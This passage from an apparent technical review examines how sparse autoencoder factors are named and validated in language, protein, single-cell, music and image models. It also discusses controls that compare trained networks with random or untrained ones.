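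The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful factors should leave less room for accidental patterns. They offer several explanations, but their data can't show which is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the dictionary may lack the right factors, or accidental patterns may have their own factors that are as easy to select as the relevant ones. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other groups' failures.

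Commenting on the post, Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't test whether an SAE decomposes embeddings well. Even a perfect decomposition might not help a sparse probe, because classifiers that use few concepts may not generalise better, for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would have people read the factors' labels and choose which factors the probe may use. One of the post's authors replied that a large gap still means the SAE failed to find the needed concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE is poor. I think both points hold for a single factor, whose failure to match a probe shows that the dictionary has no unit for the labelled property, but not whether the model has one.

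Peng and colleagues explain the same results by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. A probe needs labels for the property, and someone who has labels already knows what to look for. The probe also uses the full embedding. The SAE's coefficients are computed from that embedding, so they can't contain more information, but they can make some of it easier to extract. In SynFlowNet, a linear probe predicted drug-likeness slightly better from the 1,024 factors than from the embedding (R² was 0.033 higher). As an example of discovery, Peng and colleagues cite Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, selected the factors that predicted readers' engagement and turned the factors' descriptions into hypotheses. These hypotheses yielded more statistically significant findings than those from topic models or from a language model asked directly.

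Discovery also depends less on the factor's accuracy than detection does. Once a factor has suggested a concept, researchers can annotate new items for the concept itself and test whether it predicts engagement, without using the factor's values again. A factor that misses half of the relevant headlines is a bad detector, but annotating for the concept still finds the headlines it missed. If the description of the factor was wrong, the prediction fails.

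The same check would work for the SynFlowNet factors that match none of the listed properties. A chemist could look at the molecules that activate such a factor most strongly, write the suspected structure as a search pattern, and use RDKit to find it in molecules that weren't used to form the guess. If the factor is active on those molecules and inactive on close relatives without the structure, the structure can be added to the original list as a label for that factor.

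## What dictionaries have found in models of text, proteins, cells, music and images

Matching starts from a list of properties, so a factor that fits nothing on the list stays unnamed. Researchers who study large models usually start from each factor instead and look for a name. People can't do this for a whole dictionary. Singh and colleagues estimated that if only 1% of the 65,536 factors in one of their music dictionaries were worth naming, listening to ten ten-second clips for each would take about 18 hours, not counting time to think. Researchers therefore leave most of the naming to language models.

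### How automatic naming works

Automatic naming has two steps. First, a language model reads the inputs that activate a factor most strongly, often with some that don't activate it, and writes a short description of what the activating inputs share. Then a second model, which may be a copy of the first, uses the description to predict how strongly the factor will activate on new inputs. The factor's score is the correlation between these predictions and its actual values. Bricken and colleagues scored the factors of their one-layer model this way.

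The second step is necessary because a language model will nearly always supply a description when asked for one, even if the factor has no theme. But the score depends heavily on the test inputs. Suppose a factor fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the test has five passages where it fires and five where it doesn't. If the five where it doesn't fire come from random web pages, the descriptions "Golden Gate Bridge" and "bridges" both get perfect scores, because random pages rarely mention any bridge. If those five are about other bridges, "Golden Gate Bridge" still gets a perfect score, but "bridges" gets only half the passages right, because it implies that the factor fires on all ten.

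A name can also score well when it covers only the strongest examples. Suppose the factor has a value of 10 on five passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, 4 on five passages about San Francisco in general, and 0 on ten others. Given the name "Golden Gate Bridge", the second model predicts 1 for the first five and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 0.92, although the name covers only half the passages on which the factor is active.

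Many studies use a weaker check for the second step or skip it, so a factor named in one study may have passed a much harder test than a factor named in another.

The models also differ in what they do. Claude 3 Sonnet and MusicGen generate text and music one token at a time, and diffusion models such as SDXL Turbo generate pictures by removing noise. The protein models ESM-2 and ESMC and the cell models Geneformer and scGPT learned mainly by filling in masked parts of their input. ESMFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In the masked models, an embedding describes an existing protein or cell, using context on both sides of each position. The factors found in these embeddings are therefore evidence of how a model represents known proteins or cells, but little evidence of how a generator selects what to add next.

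### Text: Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 it was still unclear whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on embeddings from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and has since replaced. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million factors. Each used an L1 penalty, averaged fewer than 300 active factors per token, and explained at least 65% of the variance.

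Many of the factors were dead, which the team defined as never activating on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live factors, only about four times as many as the middle one, despite being eight times the size.

Some of the live factors were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fires on both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Others respond to the same concept in several languages, or to both code with a security flaw and general discussion of such flaws. By contrast, the "living room" factor that Kantamneni and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 did not fire on the French translation. The two results are compatible because Templeton and colleagues were showing what kinds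 of factor exist, and a dictionary can contain both kinds.

The team also found factors related to deception, power-seeking, bias and flattery of the user. They warn against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. It presumably has to represent deception to follow a detective story, for example.

To check the names, Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a factor's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean fit. They demonstrated this on four factors chosen for their simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The rating measures something close to precision but does not measure recall. If only a tenth of all mentions of the bridge activated the bridge factor, every passage that did so could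 still be rated 3.

Nobody could check most of the remaining names by hand. At one minute per factor, one person would need about 22 years without a break to check the live factors of the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary is also incomplete. They found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to include a factor for it.

### Proteins: ESM-2, ESMC and ESMFold

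A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, as a token. ESM-2 learned to predict hidden residues, about 15% of each sequence, from the rest. Singh and colleagues report that Simon and Zou's InterPLM project and a study by Gujral and colleagues both trained SAEs on ESM-2 and found thousands of factors. Many matched known biology, such as binding sites and functional domains, while others seemed to match nothing in the databases. InterPLM also introduced a way to name protein factors automatically.

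The share of factors that match nothing depends on what researchers compare them with. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, showed this on the smallest version of ESM-2, whose embeddings have 320 dimensions. They trained a dictionary of 10,240 factors for each of its six layers, then tried to use several kinds of information to predict where each factor fires. These were entries from InterPro, a database of protein families and domains, for whole proteins and for single residues, the residue's place in the chain, short sequence patterns, and the local shape of the folded chain. A factor counted as annotated if the prediction was significantly better than chance. The table gives the percentage of factors annotated by each method.

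| Layer | InterPro, whole protein | InterPro, residue | Place in chain | Sequence pattern | Local shape | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 42 | 62 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| 4 | 57 | 61 | 79 | 78 | 93 | 94 |
| 6 | 57 | 68 | 71 | 77 | 94 | 95 |

In layer 6, 43% or 5% of the factors are unexplained, depending on the method. The 5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a statistically significant prediction can still be inaccurate. Setlur and colleagues point out that a typical factor fires on about 1% of a protein's residues, so random guessing has an average precision of about 0.01. A method could reliably beat that and still be wrong about most of the residues it picks.

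The comparison with chance may also be too easy to pass, because the team estimated chance by shuffling the active residues within each protein. If a factor tends to fire on several neighbouring residues, shuffling separates them. Neighbouring residues have similar local shapes, since shape changes gradually along the chain, so such a factor could beat the shuffled version without tracking shape. The "local shape" data also include the nearby amino acids, so not all of that method's success comes from geometry. Still, the method distinguished some factors that share an InterPro label, which suggests that database names are often too broad.

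*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dictionary, which Candido and colleagues released in 2026 with ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The dictionary has 16,384 factors for the 2,560-dimensional embeddings of layer 60, with 64 active on each residue. A system of several GPT-5 agents described every factor and sorted the descriptions into 14 categories. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 factors), sites where other molecules bind (2,984) and domains (2,254). Another 1,189 factors concern catalysis.

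The dictionary has no unnamed factors because GPT-5 wrote a description for each one, which doesn't mean it is easier to understand than those for ESM-2. Hu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how well the descriptions predict anything. They used the factors to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes by the reaction they catalyse. A simple classifier given only which 64 factors were strongest in each protein was right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier that used three-letter fragments of the sequence and 80% for BLASTp, the standard search for similar sequences.

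This shows that the factors carry information about function, but the classifier did not use the descriptions. The benchmark also did not include a classifier trained directly on ESMC's embeddings, and such a classifier might have done as well or better.

Hu and colleagues then looked up the descriptions of the most informative factors, and the descriptions made biochemical sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, the top factor's description mentions the typical arrangement of their active site. But the factor's mutual information with the class, a measure of how much it reduces uncertainty, is only 0.025. Hydrolases make up 23% of the dataset, so the factor removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether a protein is one. The most informative factor for any class describes bundles of helices that cross a membrane, and it removes about a fifth of the uncertainty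 about whether a protein is a transport protein. The descriptions thus seem to fit narrow parts of each class, and no factor detects a whole class.

ESMFold adds a second network, the folding trunk, which turns ESM-2's embeddings into a three-dimensional structure. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries at five of the trunk's 48 blocks. Each block has a vector for every residue and another for every pair of residues. The residue dictionaries had 8,192 factors each and the pair dictionaries had 4,096, with 16 active at a time in every dictionary.

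A language model gave names to 8,567 live factors, 5,595 for residues and 2,972 for pairs. These make up 14% of the 61,440 factors in the ten dictionaries, and the rest were apparently dead.

The team checked the names more thoroughly than most. They recorded how often a factor's strongest residues were all the same amino acid, but withheld this number from the language model. The number predicted with an AUROC of 0.85 whether the language model would call the factor an amino-acid detector. This tests consistency more than accuracy, because the model had been given the residues used to compute the number. A stronger check used the coordinates of the atoms. Pair factors whose names mentioned strands, stretches of chain that lie side by side, predicted strand pairing with an AUROC of 0.94 but contacts within helices with only 0.84. For factors whose names mentioned helices, the scores were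 0.74 for strand pairing and 0.99 for contacts within helices.

Liu and colleagues found that 91% of the named pair factors concern geometry, compared with 57% of the residue factors, but they used a different prompt for each group. When they swapped the prompts, the share rose to 99% for pair factors and fell to 32% for residue factors. The factors hadn't changed, so the percentage for residue factors depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

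Probes gave clearer evidence that the two networks contribute different information. Adding the trunk's factors to ESM-2's embeddings raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.95 for predicting whether two residues touch. For properties of single residues, such as whether one binds a metal, the gain was at most 0.014. ESM-2 evidently already supplied those properties, and the trunk computes how residues are arranged relative to each other.

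### Cells: Geneformer and scGPT

Single-cell models treat a cell as a text whose tokens are its genes. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, and scGPT receives the activity levels themselves. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a dictionary for every layer of both models. Geneformer was trained to fill in masked genes, much as scGPT was, although the paper describes Geneformer's training as next-token prediction.

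Geneformer has 18 layers of 1,152 dimensions, and scGPT has 12 layers of 512. Each dictionary has four times as many factors as its layer has dimensions, which gives 4,608 for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT. In both models, 32 factors are active on each gene. To name a factor, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was strongest and used enrichment tests to check whether they overlapped with entries in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. A factor counted as annotated if it matched at least one entry.

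By this standard, 52% of Geneformer's live factors and 31% of scGPT's have a match. One matched factor in Geneformer's first layer is strongest on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that are active when cells divide, and another on genes for copying and repairing DNA. In the middle of the model, more factors match broader processes such as cell differentiation. The share of Geneformer's factors with a match falls from 59% in the first layer to 45% in the ninth, then rises to 56% before dropping to 47% in the last layer.

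However, Geneformer's annotated factors match about eight database entries each on average, and these may describe different processes, so a match doesn't always show what a factor represents. The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret, because Kendiukhov used cells from one leukaemia cell line for Geneformer and a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells for scGPT. The share of factors that can be labelled depends even more on the type of label. In layer 7 of scGPT, 32% of the factors match a database entry, but 99% are significantly more active in at least one of 56 cell types.

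Kendiukhov draws two larger conclusions from the Geneformer dictionaries that don't follow from the evidence. The first is that the model represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, or more than 70 per dimension. That number is 18 layers times 4,608 factors, minus 419 dead factors, and Kendiukhov chose the 4,608 before training. With an expansion factor of 8 instead of 4 and few dead factors, the same count would have given about 165,000 concepts.

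The figure of 70 per dimension also comes from dividing the factors of all 18 layers by the dimensions of one. Each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions, for a total of 20,736. Dividing 82,525 by 20,736 gives 3.98, which is just the expansion factor of 4 after the dead factors are removed. A concept may also be counted once for every layer in which it appears. Nearly half of these "biological concepts" match nothing in the biological databases.

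Kendiukhov also concludes that 99.8% of the factors are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds perpendicular axes, starting with the one along which the embeddings vary most. Kendiukhov counted a factor as visible if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of the top 50 axes of its layer, and only 189 factors met this threshold.

Random directions would also fail this test, because in 1,152 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a given axis is typically about 1/√1152, or 0.03. A cosine of 0.7 is about 24 times as large, so one would expect none of 82,525 random directions to pass. The 189 learned factors that passed are therefore evidence that the learned factors resemble the main axes slightly more than random directions do, the opposite of what a reader might conclude from the percentage alone.

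A factor can also fail the test even when the top axes describe it completely. A direction made of three axes in equal parts would count as invisible because its cosine with each is only 1/√3, or 0.58, although the three axes together reproduce it exactly. A better measure would be the length of each factor's projection onto all 50 axes together, compared with about 0.21 for a random direction. The result also doesn't support Kendiukhov's suggestion that linear probes underestimate what the model has learned, because a probe can use any direction, not only the main axes.

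The paper also reports that 98.7% of the matching database terms occur only among the invisible factors. These make up 99.8% of all factors, so they would have nearly all the terms in any case. Neither number is evidence that Geneformer stores features in superposition, though it may well do so.

Kendiukhov is more careful about the factors without a match. Kendiukhov groups factors that tend to fire together into modules, and between 95% and 98.5% of the unmatched factors share a module with annotated ones. This is weak evidence that they represent related biology, because each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which contain nearly all the factors. With so few modules, almost any unmatched factor would share one with annotated factors.

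### Music: MusicGen and DiffRhythm

Automatic naming is harder for sound. A token in MusicGen lasts about 20 milliseconds, too short for a listener to recognise anything, so Singh and colleagues averaged each factor's activation over a whole clip and used the ten clips with the highest averages for naming. They trained 40 dictionaries on five layers each of a large and a small MusicGen model. The dictionaries have between 4,096 and 65,536 factors each, about 1.1 million in total. Only 4,697 factors passed a filter based on how many clips a factor is active on, so more than 99% were removed before naming.

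For the rest, the team tried two ways of naming. They gave the ten clips to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which generated tags and a description, and they used audio classifiers from the Essentia software library to assign tags from fixed lists. Another model, CLAP, which places sounds and texts in a shared space, then scored how well each label fitted the clips. The Essentia tags fitted better on the whole. The team was surprised that the oldest of four Gemini versions had the best scores. This may mean that CLAP doesn't score detailed descriptions reliably, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it has significant limitations.

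They also had 80 participants, 40 for each naming method, judge ten factors each, covering 400 factors per method. For each factor, participants heard three clips, picked the candidate label that best described what the clips had in common, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's. Singh and colleagues report that 71% of the Essentia ratings were above 4, compared with 47% for Gemini.

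These results favor the classifiers, but they don't show how many names are right. All the candidate names came from the method being tested, so participants were only choosing the best of those. They may also have been more confident in a general tag such as "rock" than in a detailed description, even when the description was more informative. If the researchers had mixed in names from other factors, they could have measured how often participants chose the correct one.

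The team listened themselves and found factors for taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and hardstyle, a type of fast electronic dance music. Other factors have no standard name in music theory. One responds to any single instrument playing a single note, and another to wavering, bell-like sounds. A researcher working from a list of genres and instruments would probably have missed them.

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE's factors. They worked with compressed audio, including the format in which DiffRhythm generates songs. They avoided automatic naming because they thought current models couldn't describe sounds reliably enough. The probes identified the right pitch out of 66 in 75% to 87% of cases, but the right timbre out of 20 in only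 17% to 46%. This method assigns meanings to weighted combinations of factors and leaves the individual factors unnamed.

DiffRhythm starts from noise and refines the whole song over 32 steps. Paek and colleagues applied their probes at each step and found that pitch settled first, around step 21, then timbre, while loudness was still changing at the end. Because the dictionary describes the song as it takes shape rather than the generator's layers, the result shows the order in which the output forms but not how the network produces it.

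### Images: SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion

Diffusion models also begin with noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. SDXL Turbo needs only one to four steps, which makes it convenient to study. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) chose the four of the model's eleven transformer blocks that affected the image most. They trained a dictionary of 5,120 factors on what each block adds to the embedding at each of 16 × 16 positions in the image.

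To measure whether a factor has a consistent theme without naming the theme, they took ten random images from the 5% on which the factor was strongest and computed how similar these were to each other using CLIP, a model that compares images and texts. Random images scored 0.57, and images made from the same prompt scored 0.89. The table compares the factors with the blocks' own neurons and lists the role the team inferred for each block, partly from editing images by hand.

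| Block | Apparent role | Factors | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The factors are more consistent than the neurons in every block, but only very slightly in mid.0. To name each factor automatically, the team gave GPT-4o 14 images: five on which the factor was inactive, four on which it was increasingly active, and the five on which it was strongest. This worked only for the composition block. The team found the captions unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose effects are more subtle, so three quarters of the 20,480 factors have no automatic name, although many of those the team inspected by hand had a recognisable theme, such as collars, buttons or the lower jaws of animals.

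For the composition block, Surkov and colleagues first compared each factor's caption with the images that activated the factor most strongly. The similarity averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the caption itself, so the captions came about 70% of the way from chance to the practical maximum. To test recall, the team generated images from 100 prompts that resembled each caption. The factor was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of random ones. This is far better than chance, but the factor was still often inactive when its caption suggested it should be active. Some of these failures may come from SDXL Turbo not drawing what the prompt requested.

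The dictionaries, trained on single-step generation, also reconstructed embeddings well when the model took four steps. But a dictionary that handles every step separately can't show when something appears in the image. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) addressed this for an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by recording the embedding at six of its 50 steps and joining the six into one long vector. Each factor then describes a pattern of change over time.

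A linear prediction from the previous recorded step explains 67% of the variance in the embeddings, so a dictionary trained on the full vectors would mostly describe what stays the same between steps. Yeung and colleagues therefore kept the first embedding, subtracted the predictable part from each of the others, and trained a dictionary of 3,840 factors on the result. In this dictionary, 64% of the factors act mainly at a single transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained without the subtraction.

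The training method largely produces the contrast, as Yeung and colleagues predicted mathematically. Something that enters the picture at one step and stays there appears in every later embedding, but after the subtraction it appears only once. The 64% therefore doesn't measure how suddenly Stable Diffusion determines what the picture will look like.

A second experiment did test the factors against something known, the step at which the prompt changed. The team switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. They then used the timing of the five factors whose values changed most to work out when the switch had happened. They were right for 60% of 1,160 images, where guessing would give 25%. The dictionary trained without the subtraction did no better than guessing. The five factors didn't identify the kind of edit, however, and Yeung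 and colleagues leave open what the factors mean.

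## Testing whether a factor comes from the model's training

Even when a factor's name fits well, the property may already have been in the input, as egg was in the recipe model. To check for this, researchers can try to predict the property from the raw input, or from simple summaries of it, without using the model. They can also repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights.

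### How random layers pass on the input

Suppose an untrained network receives each atom labelled with its element, and its first layer assigns random vectors to the elements, (2, 1) to carbon and (−1, 1) to chlorine. In a molecule with three carbon atoms and one chlorine, the vectors add up to (5, 4). Doubling the second coordinate, subtracting the first and dividing by three gives (8 − 5)/3 = 1, the number of chlorine atoms. The same formula works for any number of carbons and chlorines, and a linear probe can find it from labelled examples. Such a formula exists for almost any pair of random vectors, so the probe's success is not evidence that the network learned anything.

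SynFlowNet's embeddings have 256 dimensions and its molecules contain only a few elements, so there are more than enough dimensions for a separate formula for each element. Adding more random layers makes the formulas more complicated, but it also mixes each atom's vector with those of its neighbours. A probe may therefore be able to recover properties of groups of atoms that no single atom's label contains.

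Shuffling the labels doesn't expose this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper reproduces the error using BERT, a language model, with random weights. Several directions in its embeddings correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove those correlations, but it doesn't help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network. The chlorine count is an effect of this kind, since the probe fails on shuffled labels but predicts the true ones exactly from both trained and untrained networks.

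### Comparing the embedding with chemical descriptors

A S and colleagues compared SynFlowNet's embeddings with two kinds of RDKit descriptor: simple counts, such as the number of rings, and ECFP4 fingerprints, which record the small neighbourhoods of atoms in a molecule. They trained the same linear probes on the embeddings and the descriptors for eleven properties. If a property was based on one of the counts, they removed that count so that the probe could not copy it. For example, they left out the number of rotatable bonds when testing flexibility.

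The table gives the embedding's score minus the descriptors' score. The scores are R² for numerical properties and AUROC for urea.

| Property | Difference |
|---|---|
| Complexity | +0.036 |
| Molecular weight | +0.016 |
| Size | +0.016 |
| Polarity | +0.008 |
| Drug-likeness | −0.026 |
| Lipophilicity | −0.073 |
| Urea | −0.077 |
| Flexibility | −0.202 |

For the other three properties (halogens, aromatic rings and boron), the embedding tied or led by less than 0.01. Even its largest lead is weak evidence that the model added anything, because the team had removed the ring counts behind the "complexity" score from the descriptors, but the embedding could still encode them. Size is only rescaled molecular weight, so the two count as one result.

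The input can contain more information than the descriptors' score shows. RDKit can compute drug-likeness exactly, but the linear probe on the descriptors explained only 61% of its variance, partly because the drug-likeness formula isn't linear. An embedding could therefore score higher than the descriptors just because it presents the same information in a form that suits a linear probe.

The comparison also depends on how researchers divide the molecules between training and testing the probes. A random split puts molecules with the same scaffold, or ring framework, on both sides, so a probe can do well by recognising scaffolds from the training set. A S and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a scaffold split, in which no scaffold appears on both sides. They put the largest of the dataset's 18,650 scaffold groups into the training set, so each of the 3,206 test molecules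 had a scaffold that no other molecule in the dataset shared.

The embedding's scores hardly changed, but the descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568. This moved the embedding from 0.026 behind to 0.019 ahead on that property. Across all eleven properties, it was ahead on six, level on two and behind on three. A S and colleagues think this is because the fingerprints rely more on memorised scaffolds. Since SynFlowNet's reward was drug-likeness, the reversal could also suggest that training taught it something general about what makes a molecule drug-like.

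### An untrained SynFlowNet

To check this, A S and colleagues built a network with SynFlowNet's architecture and left its weights at their random starting values. They computed its embeddings for the same 32,054 molecules and trained the same probes on them. They didn't need the trained checkpoint, which had been lost, because the test required only the network's architecture.

The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. The largest gap was on flexibility, and on size and molecular weight the untrained network was slightly better. On drug-likeness, the gap was 0.005:

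| R² for drug-likeness | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | 0.612 | 0.568 |
| Untrained network | 0.581 | not tested |
| Trained network | 0.586 | 0.587 |

The high probe scores therefore reflect the architecture and the way the input describes atoms. A S and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the untrained-network control only with the random split. The untrained network might well beat the descriptors under the scaffold split too. If its score changed as little between splits as the trained network's, it would be about 0.58, compared with 0.568 for the descriptors.

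They also acknowledge that they used only one random initialisation. Their margin of error for the untrained score, 0.016, comes from dividing the molecules in different ways, not from using different random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a test with several. If r out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)

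With one random network, p can't be lower than 0.5. With 20 random networks, it can be as low as 1/21, or 0.048. Testing more networks could show whether the 0.036 gap on flexibility is larger than the usual variation between random networks, but it is unlikely to make the 0.005 gap on drug-likeness important.

A S and colleagues didn't train an SAE on the untrained network's embeddings, which is the most important gap for this topic. Their control covers linear probes on eleven properties, so it doesn't directly test any factor, including the halogen and boron detectors. They also didn't run the control for their nonlinear probes, which predict 40 functional groups and other structural motifs.

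### Dictionaries for random language models

Language models have been through the missing experiment. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. (The first version of their paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

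- the model as it was before the first step of training;
- a model in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching output table;
- the trained model with random noise in place of its token embeddings, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

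Automatic naming should fail on the last dictionary, because nothing in its input is consistent enough to name. The team sampled 100 factors from each dictionary. A language model described each factor, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in new passages activated the factor.

In the largest model, the naming scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise input were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that naming scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. Naming scores therefore seem to become less able to separate trained networks from random ones as models grow. The SAEs also reconstructed the embeddings of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

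The scores may be so similar because an SAE can find factors for single words even in a network with random weights. One such factor is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark, and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Another has a description about duties and jobs to be accomplished, but all its strongest examples contain the word "tasks". A random network turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a direction for it. A factor for a single word gets a high score because it is easy to describe and predict.

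Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks. They computed how a factor's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of its total activation that fall on each token. A factor for a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random ones it stayed lower. High entropy alone isn't a sign of an abstract concept, since the factors for the noise input had high entropy and made no sense. But some factors in the trained model combined high entropy with a high naming score, so they responded to many different words that fitted one description.

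The average naming score hides such factors, and a sample of 100 may contain few of them. The result therefore doesn't rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does.

They also raise a possible defence of the SAEs. A random network still computes something, even if nobody designed or trained it to, and an SAE may describe that computation correctly. Suppose the input vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is the mostly zero list of coefficients. If a random layer multiplies x by a table of weights W, the output is

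Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the output is as sparse as the input. An SAE that recovers z has found real structure, but that structure comes from the text rather than from training.

Random layers may also add apparent structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU and trained SAEs on the outputs. When the input was Gaussian noise, the SAEs could rebuild the output from a sparse code nearly as well as when the input was built from sparse features. The same happened with word vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open whether a random transformer mainly preserves structure in its input or adds it, so the factors found there may describe the data or may partly describe what a ReLU does to any data.

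In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also found that factors from a random GPT-2 could get high naming scores. But unlike many factors from the trained model, these rarely reappeared when the team retrained the SAE.

### Labels that random networks fail to match

Randomizing the weights made a far greater difference in the protein model ESM-2. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) shuffled the values within each weight matrix, which keeps the same values but destroys what the model has learned. They computed new embeddings for the same proteins, trained new SAEs and looked for factors that matched 433 annotations from the protein database Swiss-Prot, including binding sites, structural motifs and domains. A factor counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

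Up to 2,548 factors per layer matched an annotation in the trained model, compared with none in the shuffled model. Simon and Zou chose the best of 20 SAEs for each layer of the trained model and the best of only six for the shuffled one, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Although no single factor from the shuffled model matched an annotation well, its embeddings may still contain information about binding sites or domains, and a probe might predict some of them better than chance.

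The shuffled model did have hundreds of factors for individual types of amino acid, such as glycine. Amino acids are ESM-2's tokens, so these factors are the protein equivalent of the ones for "Stark" and "tasks". Random layers preserved the identity of each amino acid but didn't produce factors for the larger patterns that determine where a protein binds another molecule.

This also helps explain why Heap and colleagues got such a different result. In automatic naming, a language model adapts the name to whatever the factor does, so a factor for a single token can score as well as one for an abstract concept. Simon and Zou used a fixed list of labels, and a factor for glycine can't score well on the label for a binding site that contains many different amino acids.

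Two other results fit this explanation. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from chess models with trained weights than from ones with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. With random weights, no feature reached the required score in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between the input embeddings that survive the random layers.

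SynFlowNet's halogen and boron detectors resemble the amino-acid factors more than the binding-site ones, because the network receives each atom's element as input. An SAE might well find them in the untrained network too, but the probe results don't settle this. If training made the chlorine direction ten times as long, an ideal linear probe would score the same, since it could divide its weight by ten. But giving chlorine its own factor would reduce the SAE's reconstruction error much more than before, so training could turn a property that was always readable into a separate factor.

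A S and colleagues have released the embeddings of both the trained and untrained networks, so anyone can run the test. Whoever runs it would need to use the same dictionary size, sparsity and resampling for both networks, and several random seeds. They could then check whether each dictionary has a factor that is active on the same chlorinated molecules. Comparing the factors' directions would be meaningless, since the two networks use their 256 dimensions differently.

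### What a gap or a tie shows

If the descriptors predict a property as well as the embedding does, the embedding's score is not evidence that the model contributed anything. If the embedding does better than the descriptors but no better than the untrained network, the architecture explains the improvement. The score is evidence that training made the property easier to read from the embedding, or gave it its own factor, only if it clearly exceeds the scores of several untrained networks.

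Even then, some of the trained network's lead over its starting point may come from the scale of its weights alone, since training changes that scale as well as what the weights encode. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained model's resembled that model more closely than the network from before training did. Researchers can check for this effect by shuffling the trained weights, as Simon and Zou did, or by drawing new random weights at the same scale. Neither check is possible for SynFlowNet, because its checkpoint is lost.

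If the trained weights are still available, researchers can also randomise one part of the network at a time to see which layers a property depends on. They can use checkpoints saved during training to see when the property appeared.

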